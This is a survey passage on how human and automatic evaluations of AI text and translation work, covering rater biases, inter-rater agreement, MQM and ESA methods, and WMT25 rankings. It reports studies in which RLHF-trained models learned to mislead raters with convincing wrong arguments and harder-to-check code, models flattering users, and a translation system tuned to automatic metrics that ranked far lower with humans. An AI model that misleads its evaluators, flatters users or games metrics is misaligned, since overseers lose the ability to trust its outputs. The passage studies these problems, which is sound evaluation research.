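Asking about accuracy and style separately shows which quality a rater meant to judge, but it doesn't make the rater check the facts. Hosking and colleagues had already asked separate questions and told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Part of the difficulty is that people's general impression of a response affects how they rate its specific qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly called it irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, although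 being off the subject didn't make its facts any less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters and paying them for accuracy.

Length also influences which output people prefer. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a study of answers to research questions, a difference in length shifted the chance of winning a human vote by 21.4 percentage points, while the study's measure of difference in content had no significant effect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 29,347 ratings of AI responses by 1,396 people, who had first said which qualities mattered to them. On average, participants scored the importance of being factual and informative at 89 out of 100. Yet their ratings were at least as strongly associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't mentioned, as with text-based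 measures of the qualities it had asked about.

This doesn't show that people were deceiving themselves, because counting features of a text is a crude way to measure whether it is factual, and people who valued a quality did favour models that other participants perceived as strong in it. A preference for length isn't always a mistake either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also found that people who asked for longer answers gave length more weight in their ratings, as one would expect if they wanted more detail. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that AI's longer medical answers can help patients understand, though they can also be wordy.

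It is therefore hard to say when a preference for long answers is a bias. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare language models, also says that the effects of length, confidence and emojis are difficult to separate from genuine preference. On the strong reading, whatever people prefer is better, so there would be nothing to separate. Researchers who correct for a length bias assume that quality is something other than what people prefer, so they have already adopted the weak reading.

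The evidence on whether people prefer flattery is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of human preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose flattering responses only about half the time, while LLM judges chose them 75–85% of the time. Even a slight preference for flattery could matter if developers train a model on many such choices. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

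Agreement can do harm when the user is wrong. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested language models on medical questions in which a simulated patient pressed a mistaken belief about the diagnosis. After three turns of the mildest pressure the study reports, the models' accuracy had fallen by 11 to 32 percentage points. A patient might be pleased with the agreeable answer until the treatment failed. Warning people about flattery may not help much. The paper cites research in which such warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

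Expert raters seem to resist some of these effects. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes by the general public on answers from models that search the web. It estimated a weight for each feature of an answer, where a positive weight means the feature helped the answer win. Citations that supported the text had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had a weight of 0.27. People apparently liked to see citations but didn't check whether they supported the text.

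*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,832 votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradictory ones counted against an answer, at −0.154. Length had a weight of 0.141, less than half the 0.33 in *Search Arena*. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because *SciArena* also removed bold text and bullet points and standardised the format of the answers. But the difference in how voters treated bad citations is probably too large for formatting to explain. The judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the list of references.

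### Wrong answers that persuade

People may also miss errors they are actively looking for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers so that they could count the raters' mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.

In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. A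 program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for its problem, 34 on average.

The researchers compared outputs from before and after training. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes about general chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that students relied on a few simple tests.

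| Task and training signal | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Incorrect outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

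Training raised the raters' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs became hardly any more correct. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The raters earned more for correct verdicts, and the readers used their full three minutes, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. Before training, a model's arguments for a wrong answer were often contradictory. After training, they were more consistent, and any invented evidence was more convincing. The programs written after training were harder to read, so students had to rely on their own tests, which the incorrect programs often passed.

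Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious problem with the evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward models saw none of the passage, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The language model therefore had little to learn except how to sound persuasive.

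When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, the one based on chatbot votes, and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates the effect.

This criticism badly weakens the claim about ordinary training, but it does little to support premise 3. Regardless of how the model learned to write its arguments, people with the passage in front of them accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. They had accepted more than 40% even before the training that Chandna and colleagues criticise. An evaluator who collected only these verdicts would have concluded that the model had improved.

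More time would probably help, since the known answers also came from people, but with no time limit. The raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too little time to read it carefully. Premise 3 is much more plausible for careful readers than for hurried ones. But Wen and colleagues note that untimed expert judgment costs too much to use at scale, and they suspect that many of the votes companies rely on come from people who spend about a minute on each comparison.

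AI could do some of the checking instead, by criticising an answer, writing extra tests for a program or arguing the other side. According to Wen and colleagues, researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. The AI may also have faults, such as the preference for flattery that *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found in LLM judges. When Zhao and colleagues had language models choose between scientific answers, the best model, o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65% of the time, whereas two researchers agreed with each other 82% of the time in a separate sample. Newer models may well do better. The safest help is a finding that the rater can verify, such as a sentence that contradicts a claim or an input that makes a program fail, because the rater then doesn't have to trust the AI.

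### Raters who disagree

Careful and well-informed people can still prefer different outputs. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers trained at leading US creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Two groups of readers, 28 with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) background and 516 others with a college education, then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

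When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, MFA readers preferred the human passages for writing quality, while general readers preferred the AI ones. The odds of choosing the AI passage were 0.13 times the odds of choosing the human one among MFA readers, and 1.82 times among general readers. The MFA readers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.41. The general readers' kappa was 0.08, barely above chance.

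The MFA readers had some stake in the result because they had written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages. But for the first set of passages, which output is better depends on whose preference counts. Pooling all the votes would not avoid that decision, because the result would favor whichever group the researchers had recruited more of.

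Raters' preferences may not combine into a single ranking, even when every rater counts equally. Suppose one rater ranks three summaries A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Any method that picks a winner here must add a rule that doesn't come from the preferences.

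Some disagreements are about facts, and counting votes is the wrong way to settle them. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in urban India to choose between Verity, a chatbot that advised rest and refused to prescribe medication, and Max, one that was willing to prescribe it. More educated participants chose Verity 64% of the time on average, and less educated participants 28%. One participant found Verity "too passive". If rest is the right treatment, a preference for Max doesn't make its drugs effective. But the votes do show that advice to rest needs a better explanation if patients are to follow it.

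Other differences arise because people want different things. The raters in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, for instance, differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. An output can then be better for one reader and worse for another without either being mistaken. A system could in principle adapt to each reader, but Chen and colleagues predicted people's choices only 0.13 percentage points better by using personal information about them, whereas a better model of shared preferences gained 1.11 points.

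One sensible answer is to ask the intended readers, as Carroll did in 1966 when he relied on students who couldn't read Russian. This works well when those readers can judge the quality in question, but otherwise different people may have to judge different qualities. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate chatbots' medical answers. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. For Gemini, higher accuracy went with greater lay trust. The groups were tiny, but the ChatGPT result shows why neither group's ratings can replace the other's. Somebody also has to decide how much detail to give up for clarity, which depends on what the advice is for.

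### Tests, proofs and outcomes

For some outputs, correctness rather than human preference settles which is better. Programmers use unit tests, small automatic checks of particular results, to find out whether a program returns the right result for a given input. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. It will accept a valid proof that readers find ugly, even if they would prefer an elegant one that it rejects.

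Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows the problem with treating agreement with people as the source of a metric's authority. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts on the programs, while passing the full set had a correlation of only 0.49. By step 4 of the argument, the two easy tests would therefore measure correctness better than the full set, which can't be right because the full set includes them. The two easy tests agreed more closely with the students because they missed many of the same errors that the students missed.

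These tasks arguably fall outside the argument, since a machine can check the result and so they aren't open-ended. But many open-ended outputs contain parts that can be true or false, such as the dates in a biography, the sums in a financial report or the citations in a long answer, and the same reasoning applies to those parts. A metric that catches an error the raters missed should not be scored lower for disagreeing with them.

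Even a program that passes every test can fail on an input that nobody thought to include, or be too tangled to maintain. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician has to judge whether that statement expresses the intended theorem, and which of two valid proofs explains more. Human preference still matters when choosing among correct outputs.

Where no test exists, developers can check preferences against measured outcomes. In the hospital study that Reiter and Belz described, a developer who asked only for opinions would have chosen graphs, although written summaries led to better decisions. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* stresses the importance of measuring outcomes but notes that such measurements are much harder to standardise than ratings. A difference in outcomes may also have many causes besides the text.

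Judging outputs by their outcomes still requires human values. A health leaflet might persuade more people to see a doctor but also frighten many who are well, and someone must decide whether that is an improvement. For a poem, it is hard to think of an outcome that matters more than what readers make of it.

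## Collecting human judgments

The result of a human evaluation depends on what researchers show the raters, what they ask them to record and whom they recruit. Most of the methods described here come from translation, where WMT has changed its method several times.

### Scales, rankings and choices

In 2006, WMT's raters scored translations from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency. Researchers usually average such scores to rate a system. Van der Lee and colleagues found that the five-point scale was the most common in the 2018 papers they surveyed. They recommend a seven-point scale with clear descriptions instead, because most experiments on rating scales have found seven points more reliable.

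Averaging assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and only one justified it. They also prove that averages can reverse a rater's preference even when the steps are equal. Suppose a rater values each text at some exact number between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to the next whole mark:

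| System | Rater's exact values | Average value | Marks given | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 and 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 and 3 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.1 and 3.1 | 2.6 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |

The rater gets more from X on average, but Y has the higher average mark. This happens whenever X's lead in average value is smaller than the extra amount that rounding adds to Y's average. Here X leads by 0.4, and rounding adds 0.9 more to Y than to X. Rounding adds less than one point to any text, so it can reverse a preference only when the systems' average values are less than a point apart. New systems are often that close to the ones they aim to replace.

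WMT later switched to ranking, which had proved faster and more consistent in 2007, and kept it as the official method until 2016. Like a pairwise preference, a ranking shows only relative quality, so a system can look weak just because it was compared with strong ones. Ranking is also harder to use for long documents than for sentences, because five translations of a long document don't fit easily on a screen.

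In 2017 WMT adopted direct assessment, in which raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Depending on the language pair, they compare it with the original or with a reference translation. Raters who use a reference may penalise a correct translation for differing from it. One rater may give most translations 60 and another 90, so WMT converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. An 85 from a lenient rater with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 5 becomes −1, while a 70 from a strict rater with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 becomes +1.

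This correction can go wrong when a rater happens to receive unusually good translations, because it treats the high scores as leniency. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that scores from different people are comparable only if the raters agree on what the best and worst possible outputs are. Researchers can get raters to agree on this for a translation by showing them a correct and an incorrect version, but they can't do the same for a story because they have no way to show raters the best possible one.

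Pairwise preferences don't need a rating scale, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. WMT aimed to evaluate 18 systems for each language pair in 2025, which makes 153 pairs of systems. Win counts also don't reflect how bad the losses are. If one medical chatbot gives slightly clearer advice than another on nine questions out of ten and dangerous advice on the tenth, it wins 90% of the comparisons even though few hospitals would choose it.

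Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking about whole systems instead. After reading several outputs from each of two systems, raters estimate the percentage chance that one is a better writer than the other. In their test, 90 crowdworkers each read stories for five prompts, written by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. The researchers expected readers to prefer each model to the next smallest, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to have no preference between human stories and the largest model's. The percentage estimates matched all five expectations, while ordinary ratings from 1 to 5 matched only two.

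The marks did better than that figure suggests, putting the four models in the expected order, although two of the gaps weren't statistically significant. Raters were expected to have no preference between human text and the largest model's because readers in an earlier study couldn't tell them apart, but those readers might still have liked one more. In Porter and Machery's experiment, readers couldn't identify the AI poems but still rated them higher for beauty. The percentage estimates show how confident raters are that one system is better, but not how much better it is.

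### Marking the errors

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters highlight each error in a translation and record its category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity, instead of giving an overall mark. A formula then turns the errors into a penalty score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which a major error adds 5 points to the penalty and a minor one adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse gets 25. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, so the penalty runs from 0 to 25.

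Suppose the original is *Le vaccin n'est pas recommandé aux enfants de moins de deux ans*, and the system writes "The vaccine is recommended to children below two years". A rater might mark three errors:

| Error | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "not" is missing | Major | 5 |
| "recommended to" instead of "recommended for" | Minor | 1 |
| "below two years" instead of "under two" | Minor | 1 |
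| **Total** | | **7** |

A translation with the correct advice and five awkward phrases would score 5, which is only slightly better. Whether that difference is reasonable depends on the weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking stable with telling systems apart. They didn't measure how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one.

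MQM is also hard to apply. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) complain that its full version has about 200 subcategories, some of which overlap, and that many errors fall between "minor" and "major" in severity.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler version of MQM. Raters mark errors as minor or major without categorising them, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. WMT ranks systems by this score, and the marks mainly serve to make raters look for errors before scoring. A rater would mark the same three errors in the vaccine sentence, using a special tag for the missing word, and might then give it 30. No formula links the errors to the score, so another rater might give it 10 because a parent could act on the false advice. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine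 Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two.

Neither method gives explicit credit for good writing. When a translation researcher re-examined some of the English–Serbian translations from 2025, she also marked passages that were exceptionally natural and kept the full meaning. The system with the most such passages had finished in the middle of the official ranking, partly because it also made a fair number of mistakes. Literary texts received the highest scores at WMT25, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because an error-free translation can still lose the author's voice.

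*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) makes two changes to ESA. Raters see several translations of the same document side by side, so they need to read the original only once, and an error in one translation can alert them to the same error in another. They also score in steps of five, with a description of each part of the scale. A translation at 85–100 needs little or no proofreading, while one at 0–20 distorts the meaning and is unusable without complete retranslation. It can be unclear which description applies. The vaccine sentence, for example, reverses the meaning of the original, but a proofreader could correct it by adding one word.

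In a small trial with one translation on screen, the new guidelines reduced the average difference between two raters' scores from 15.9 points to 13.4, though raters took slightly longer. A larger trial used English–Japanese translations by nine systems and a person, and varied how many the raters saw at once:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two raters | Average difference when one rater scored the same translation twice | Errors marked per segment |
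|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which took 31% less time per segment than showing one and produced the closest agreement between raters. But raters marked fewer errors when they saw several translations, so they may have saved some of that time by searching less carefully. A translation also scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. This effect is too small to matter much if researchers choose at random which translations appear together.

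### How far raters agree

Inter-rater agreement is how far raters who judge the same outputs give the same verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they match, but raters who answered at random would sometimes match too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each answer. Suppose Anna and Ben check 100 summaries for false claims:

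| | Ben passes it | Ben fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Anna passes it | 68 | 12 |
| Anna fails it | 12 | 8 |

The two raters match on 76 of 100 summaries, so *p*ₒ is 0.76. Each passes 80%. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both fail 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. If each had passed only half the summaries and they had still matched on 76, *p*ₑ would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.52.

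Because the same percentage agreement can produce very different kappas, van der Lee and colleagues advise researchers to report both. Of the papers in their sample that included a human evaluation, only 12.5% reported any measure of agreement, and most of the values lay between 0.3 and 0.5. Low agreement isn't always a fault, since raters who notice different problems are useful when the aim is to find problems in a text.

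Cohen's kappa in this basic form treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as no smaller than one between 1 and 5, which makes it a poor fit for detailed scales. For scores from 0 to 100, researchers often use a correlation instead. At WMT25, all the raters for a language pair scored one common set of translations, and the organisers calculated the correlation between each pair of raters. The averages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic:

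| Translation from English into | Correlation between raters | Number of raters | Seconds per segment | Lowest and highest average score of any system or human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 0.96 | 3 | 40.3 | 0.9 and 78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 0.85 | 4 | 96.8 | 1.7 and 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 0.69 | 5 | 62.0 | 10.5 and 87.5 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 2 | 23.0 | 79.8 and 90.3 |
| Estonian | 0.53 | 8 | 90.1 | 32.4 and 83.1 |
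| Japanese | 0.28 | 40 | 89.2 | 67.8 and 89.2 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 39 | 96.2 | 70.5 and 88.4 |
| Maasai | 0.17 | 4 | 56.9 | 0.5 and 9.8 |

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the time raters took nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. The last column suggests that agreement depended more on how much the translations differed in quality. Several systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task was Egyptian Arabic, and raters can easily agree that such a translation is much worse than a good one. Nearly all the Maasai translations were bad and most of the Chinese ones were good, so raters had to agree about much smaller differences. Ukrainian doesn't fit this pattern, but its figure comes from only two people. A high correlation may therefore show that the translations were easy to tell apart, and the 0.17 for Maasai doesn't by itself show that its raters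 were careless.

The rating method also affects agreement. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement under MQM of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, and describes both as significantly better than agreement under simpler scales.

Agreement doesn't prove that raters are right, because they can share a mistake. If Anna and Ben both trust confident summaries without checking them, they will pass the same false claims and their kappa will rise. In the English–Serbian evaluation, the correlation was a respectable 0.57, but the researcher who re-examined it found that the raters had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and had marked some correct passages as errors. In some segments they had marked every word because the system had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic,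 but their scores for those segments ranged from 10 to 90.

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and the task specified Cyrillic, so some penalty for using Latin was fair. But raters who marked every word as an error weren't recording which words were mistranslated. In a sample of one system's output, the official raters marked 76.6% of the words as errors, while the researcher marked 14.7%. Her marking is one person's judgment, though any reader of Serbian can check parts of it, such as whether a word exists.

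### Who the raters are

Freitag and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by re-evaluating translations from WMT 2020. For each language pair, Chinese–English and English–German, they took ten sets of translations, by machines and people, and had six professional translators mark errors under MQM, with three of the six judging each segment. The original Chinese–English judgments came from crowdworkers, who compared the translations with a reference. The original English–German judgments came from a mix of researchers and translators.

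The new ranking had little in common with the old one for English–German, and for Chinese–English the correlation between them was negative. But the professionals had used a different method as well as different expertise. The researchers therefore also asked crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals to rate the same translations on an identical scale from 0 to 6. Four of the translations show what happened:

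| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English–German | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Human translation, Chinese–English | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| THUNLP, Chinese–English | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |
| DiDi_NLP, Chinese–English | 2nd | 9th | 9th | 9th |

The two groups of professionals mostly agreed on the ranking even though they used different methods, whereas professionals and crowdworkers often disagreed even with the same scale, so expertise seems to have mattered more than method. Some of the crowdworkers' odd results may be noise, because they rated each segment only once and their averages for the Chinese–English systems were all within 0.3 points of each other. Noise is a less likely explanation for their rating of the English–German paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded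 an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

Even professionals differ in strictness. In the Chinese–English evaluation, the most lenient rater gave penalties 29% below the average and the strictest 26% above it. Each rater judged all ten translations of each document they received, so that these differences would not favour any system.

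Popov and colleagues tested whether better-qualified raters with more time would find more. They took translations of 497 English segments into Russian from WMT24, by seven systems and one person. Thirteen professional linguists judged them with a new method, RATE, in which raters give each error one of five levels of severity and then score accuracy and fluency separately. For comparison, a group of in-house raters with good English but not necessarily any experience of translation used ESA, almost exactly as the WMT24 raters had. In the table, a "group" is a set of systems that the scores couldn't separate:

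| Raters and method | Median time per segment | Errors found per segment | Groups by 0–100 score | Groups by error penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| In-house raters, ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 6 | 5 |
| Professional linguists, RATE | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 7 | 8 |

The linguists found about seven times as many errors as the WMT24 raters and could tell all eight sets of translations apart. In-house raters using the old method found five times as many errors as the WMT24 raters, so much of the improvement didn't depend on the new method. The linguists differed from the in-house raters in both expertise and method, so the study can't show which difference accounts for their further gain.

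The linguists marked 90% of the errors that the WMT24 raters had found, so they weren't simply looking for different things. Still, marking more errors doesn't necessarily make a rater more accurate, and some marks may reflect personal taste. The human translation came first for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two machine translation systems, so the overall winner depends on how much weight each quality gets. The study covers only one language pair, and most of its researchers work for Yandex, whose system was among those they judged. That system finished in the middle, with no obvious sign of favouritism.

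Untrained raters may do worse partly because they look at the wrong things. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 390 crowdworkers whether people or GPT-3 had written short stories, news articles and recipes. The crowdworkers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, and agreement between them was close to zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky based their expectation of indifference on this study. In a sample of 150 explanations, the crowdworkers commented on form, such as spelling and style, almost twice as often as on content. They cited the same features, including spelling mistakes, as evidence for both human and machine authors.

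Clark and colleagues then tried three short kinds of training with new raters. Showing them three examples with the answers explained worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55%. It also doubled the share of their comments that were about content. These raters were guessing who wrote a text rather than judging its quality, so they might still have recognised a dull story. But a reliance on spelling and style may help explain why Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed so many factual errors.

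Experts aren't the best choice for every question. Van der Lee and colleagues write that expert judgments predict ordinary readers' reactions only to a limited extent, and that experts tend to bring their own opinions to the task.

### Running the evaluation

Researchers should hide which system wrote which output, because raters' beliefs about the author can change their verdicts. They should also vary the order of the outputs. Raters tire and learn what to expect, so a system that always comes last may be rated higher or lower for reasons unrelated to its output. Showing four outputs in every possible order would take 24 versions of the task, but van der Lee and colleagues think a random order is usually enough. They also suggest starting with a practice round that includes very good and very bad examples, so that raters don't have to adjust their standards halfway through.

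Some errors are visible only in context. Popov and colleagues give the example of a text in which "squash" is translated as a pumpkin in one place and a courgette in another. Each sentence might look fine alone, so raters need to see the whole document. WMT25 also gave raters the video when the original was speech, and a screenshot when it was a conversation on social media.

Researchers repeat some items to check how reliable the scores are. Giving the same output to two raters measures their agreement, and giving it to one rater twice measures that rater's consistency. In the Contrastive ESA trial, raters who saw one translation at a time differed from their own earlier scores by almost ten points on average. Errors of that size largely cancel out over hundreds of segments, but they make a single score unreliable.

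Many researchers include trick questions to catch inattentive raters. Van der Lee and colleagues warn that excluding people who fail such checks can make the sample unrepresentative. WMT25 dropped its quality-control checks because they were expensive and unreliable.

Freitag and colleagues estimated from their data that a dependable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English, with one rating per segment. The same number of ratings gives a more dependable ranking when researchers spread it over many documents, take a few consecutive sentences from each, and use the same sentences for every system. Having the same rater judge all the translations of a sentence also helps.

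Careful human judgment is slow and expensive. At their median speed, Popov and colleagues' linguists would need about 420 hours to judge all 3,976 translated segments, compared with 38 hours at the WMT24 raters' speed. The linguists also earned twice the in-house raters' hourly rate. Clark and colleagues' untrained raters received $1.25 for judging five texts, based on an estimated $10 an hour. Paying a fixed amount per task rewards speed, which is a poor incentive when errors are hard to find.

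Reiter (2021) advises researchers to allow several weeks for a good evaluation and several months for a very good one, and to run a small pilot first because people often misunderstand a task that seemed clear to its designer. Few teams can do this for every version of a system, so Reiter suggests treating cheap human ratings like an automatic metric and relying on them only if they have been shown to agree well with careful ones.

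## Ranking the strongest systems

When several good systems have average ratings within a point or two of each other, their order may be due to chance. A fair ranking has to show which differences are too large for chance to explain. WMT does this with expert ratings of translations, and Arena, a public voting site, does it with voters' choices between pairs of chatbot answers.

### From ratings to ranks at WMT25

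WMT had 60 translation systems to evaluate in 2025, too many for raters to judge in every language, so Kocmi and colleagues used automatic metrics to choose a shortlist for each of 16 language pairs. For most pairs they combined five metrics (two LLM judges and three models trained to predict human ratings) into a single score called AutoRank, in which 1 is the best system. They first took the eight best small open systems, then added the best of the rest until they had about 18. Systems that missed the shortlist kept their automatic rank as the official result, so raters could not correct the rank of a good system that the metrics had underrated.

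Raters then judged the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. A system's human score is its average over these segments. To find out whether one system was really better than another, the organisers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems segment by segment.

Suppose system X beats system Y by 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 points on six segments and loses by 2 points and 1 point on two others. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the eight differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 8 for the largest, regardless of which system won. The ranks of Y's wins add up to 3 and those of X's wins to 33. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, which is below WMT's 5% threshold for a significant difference. If Y's two wins had been by the widest margins, the sums would have been 15 and 21,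 which is far from significant, even though X would still have won six of the eight segments.

The organisers list the systems by average score and give each one a rank range. The range starts at the system's own place and extends up and down until it reaches a system that differs significantly. Systems whose ranges overlap, directly or through a neighbour, form a cluster. These are the first eight entries for English–Japanese:

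| System | AutoRank | Human score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | none | 89.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |
| Algharb | 3.3 | 85.7 | 2–6 |
| Mistral Medium | 5.5 | 84.8 | 2–5 |
| Wenyiil | 3.0 | 84.4 | 3–6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 83.7 | 5–6 |
| CommandA-WMT | 3.7 | 82.2 | 7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 |

Gemini's range stops at 4 because it was significantly better than Wenyiil in fifth place. Algharb's average was only 0.1 lower than Gemini's, but Algharb was not significantly better than Wenyiil or GPT-4.1, so its range runs to 6. This can happen because the test uses the differences on individual segments, not the averages. Algharb's range overlaps those of all its neighbours, so the five systems from Gemini to GPT-4.1 share a cluster, and the human translation is alone in the top cluster.

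A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. For English–Chinese, Algharb ranked first alone with 88.4, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT with 88.2, but no reader would notice a 0.2-point difference. Some of the significant differences are also likely to be false positives. Nineteen entries make 171 pairs, and if all the entries were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce eight or nine "significant" differences on average.

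### The system that metrics liked best

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human raters put it in the top cluster for only three pairs. Their favourite was Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top cluster for 14 of the 16 pairs among machine systems, and for 10 when human translations are included.

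During training, Tencent rewarded Shy-hunyuan-MT for high scores on two metrics, XCOMET and an LLM judge called GEMBA. AutoRank included other versions of both, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest is why the system did so well in the automatic ranking. Several other systems that used metrics in training, or to choose among their own candidate translations, also did worse with human raters than with AutoRank. When the organisers released the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that these might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidates, and that the human ranking would replace them.

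The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Shy-hunyuan-MT also led the automatic ranking for Maasai, where the organisers doubted that metrics such as XCOMET and GEMBA worked. They relied instead on chrF++, which counts the short runs of characters and words that an output shares with a reference. Raters ranked the system sixth. This may be weak evidence about the other languages, because no translations into Maasai, human or machine, averaged as much as 10 points out of 100.

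The system was still good. It was second only to Gemini for English–Russian and English–Czech, and the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs. But the metrics were wrong to rank it first, which is a serious fault in a ranking meant to identify the best system.

English–Egyptian Arabic produced a much larger reversal:

| System | AutoRank | Human score | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
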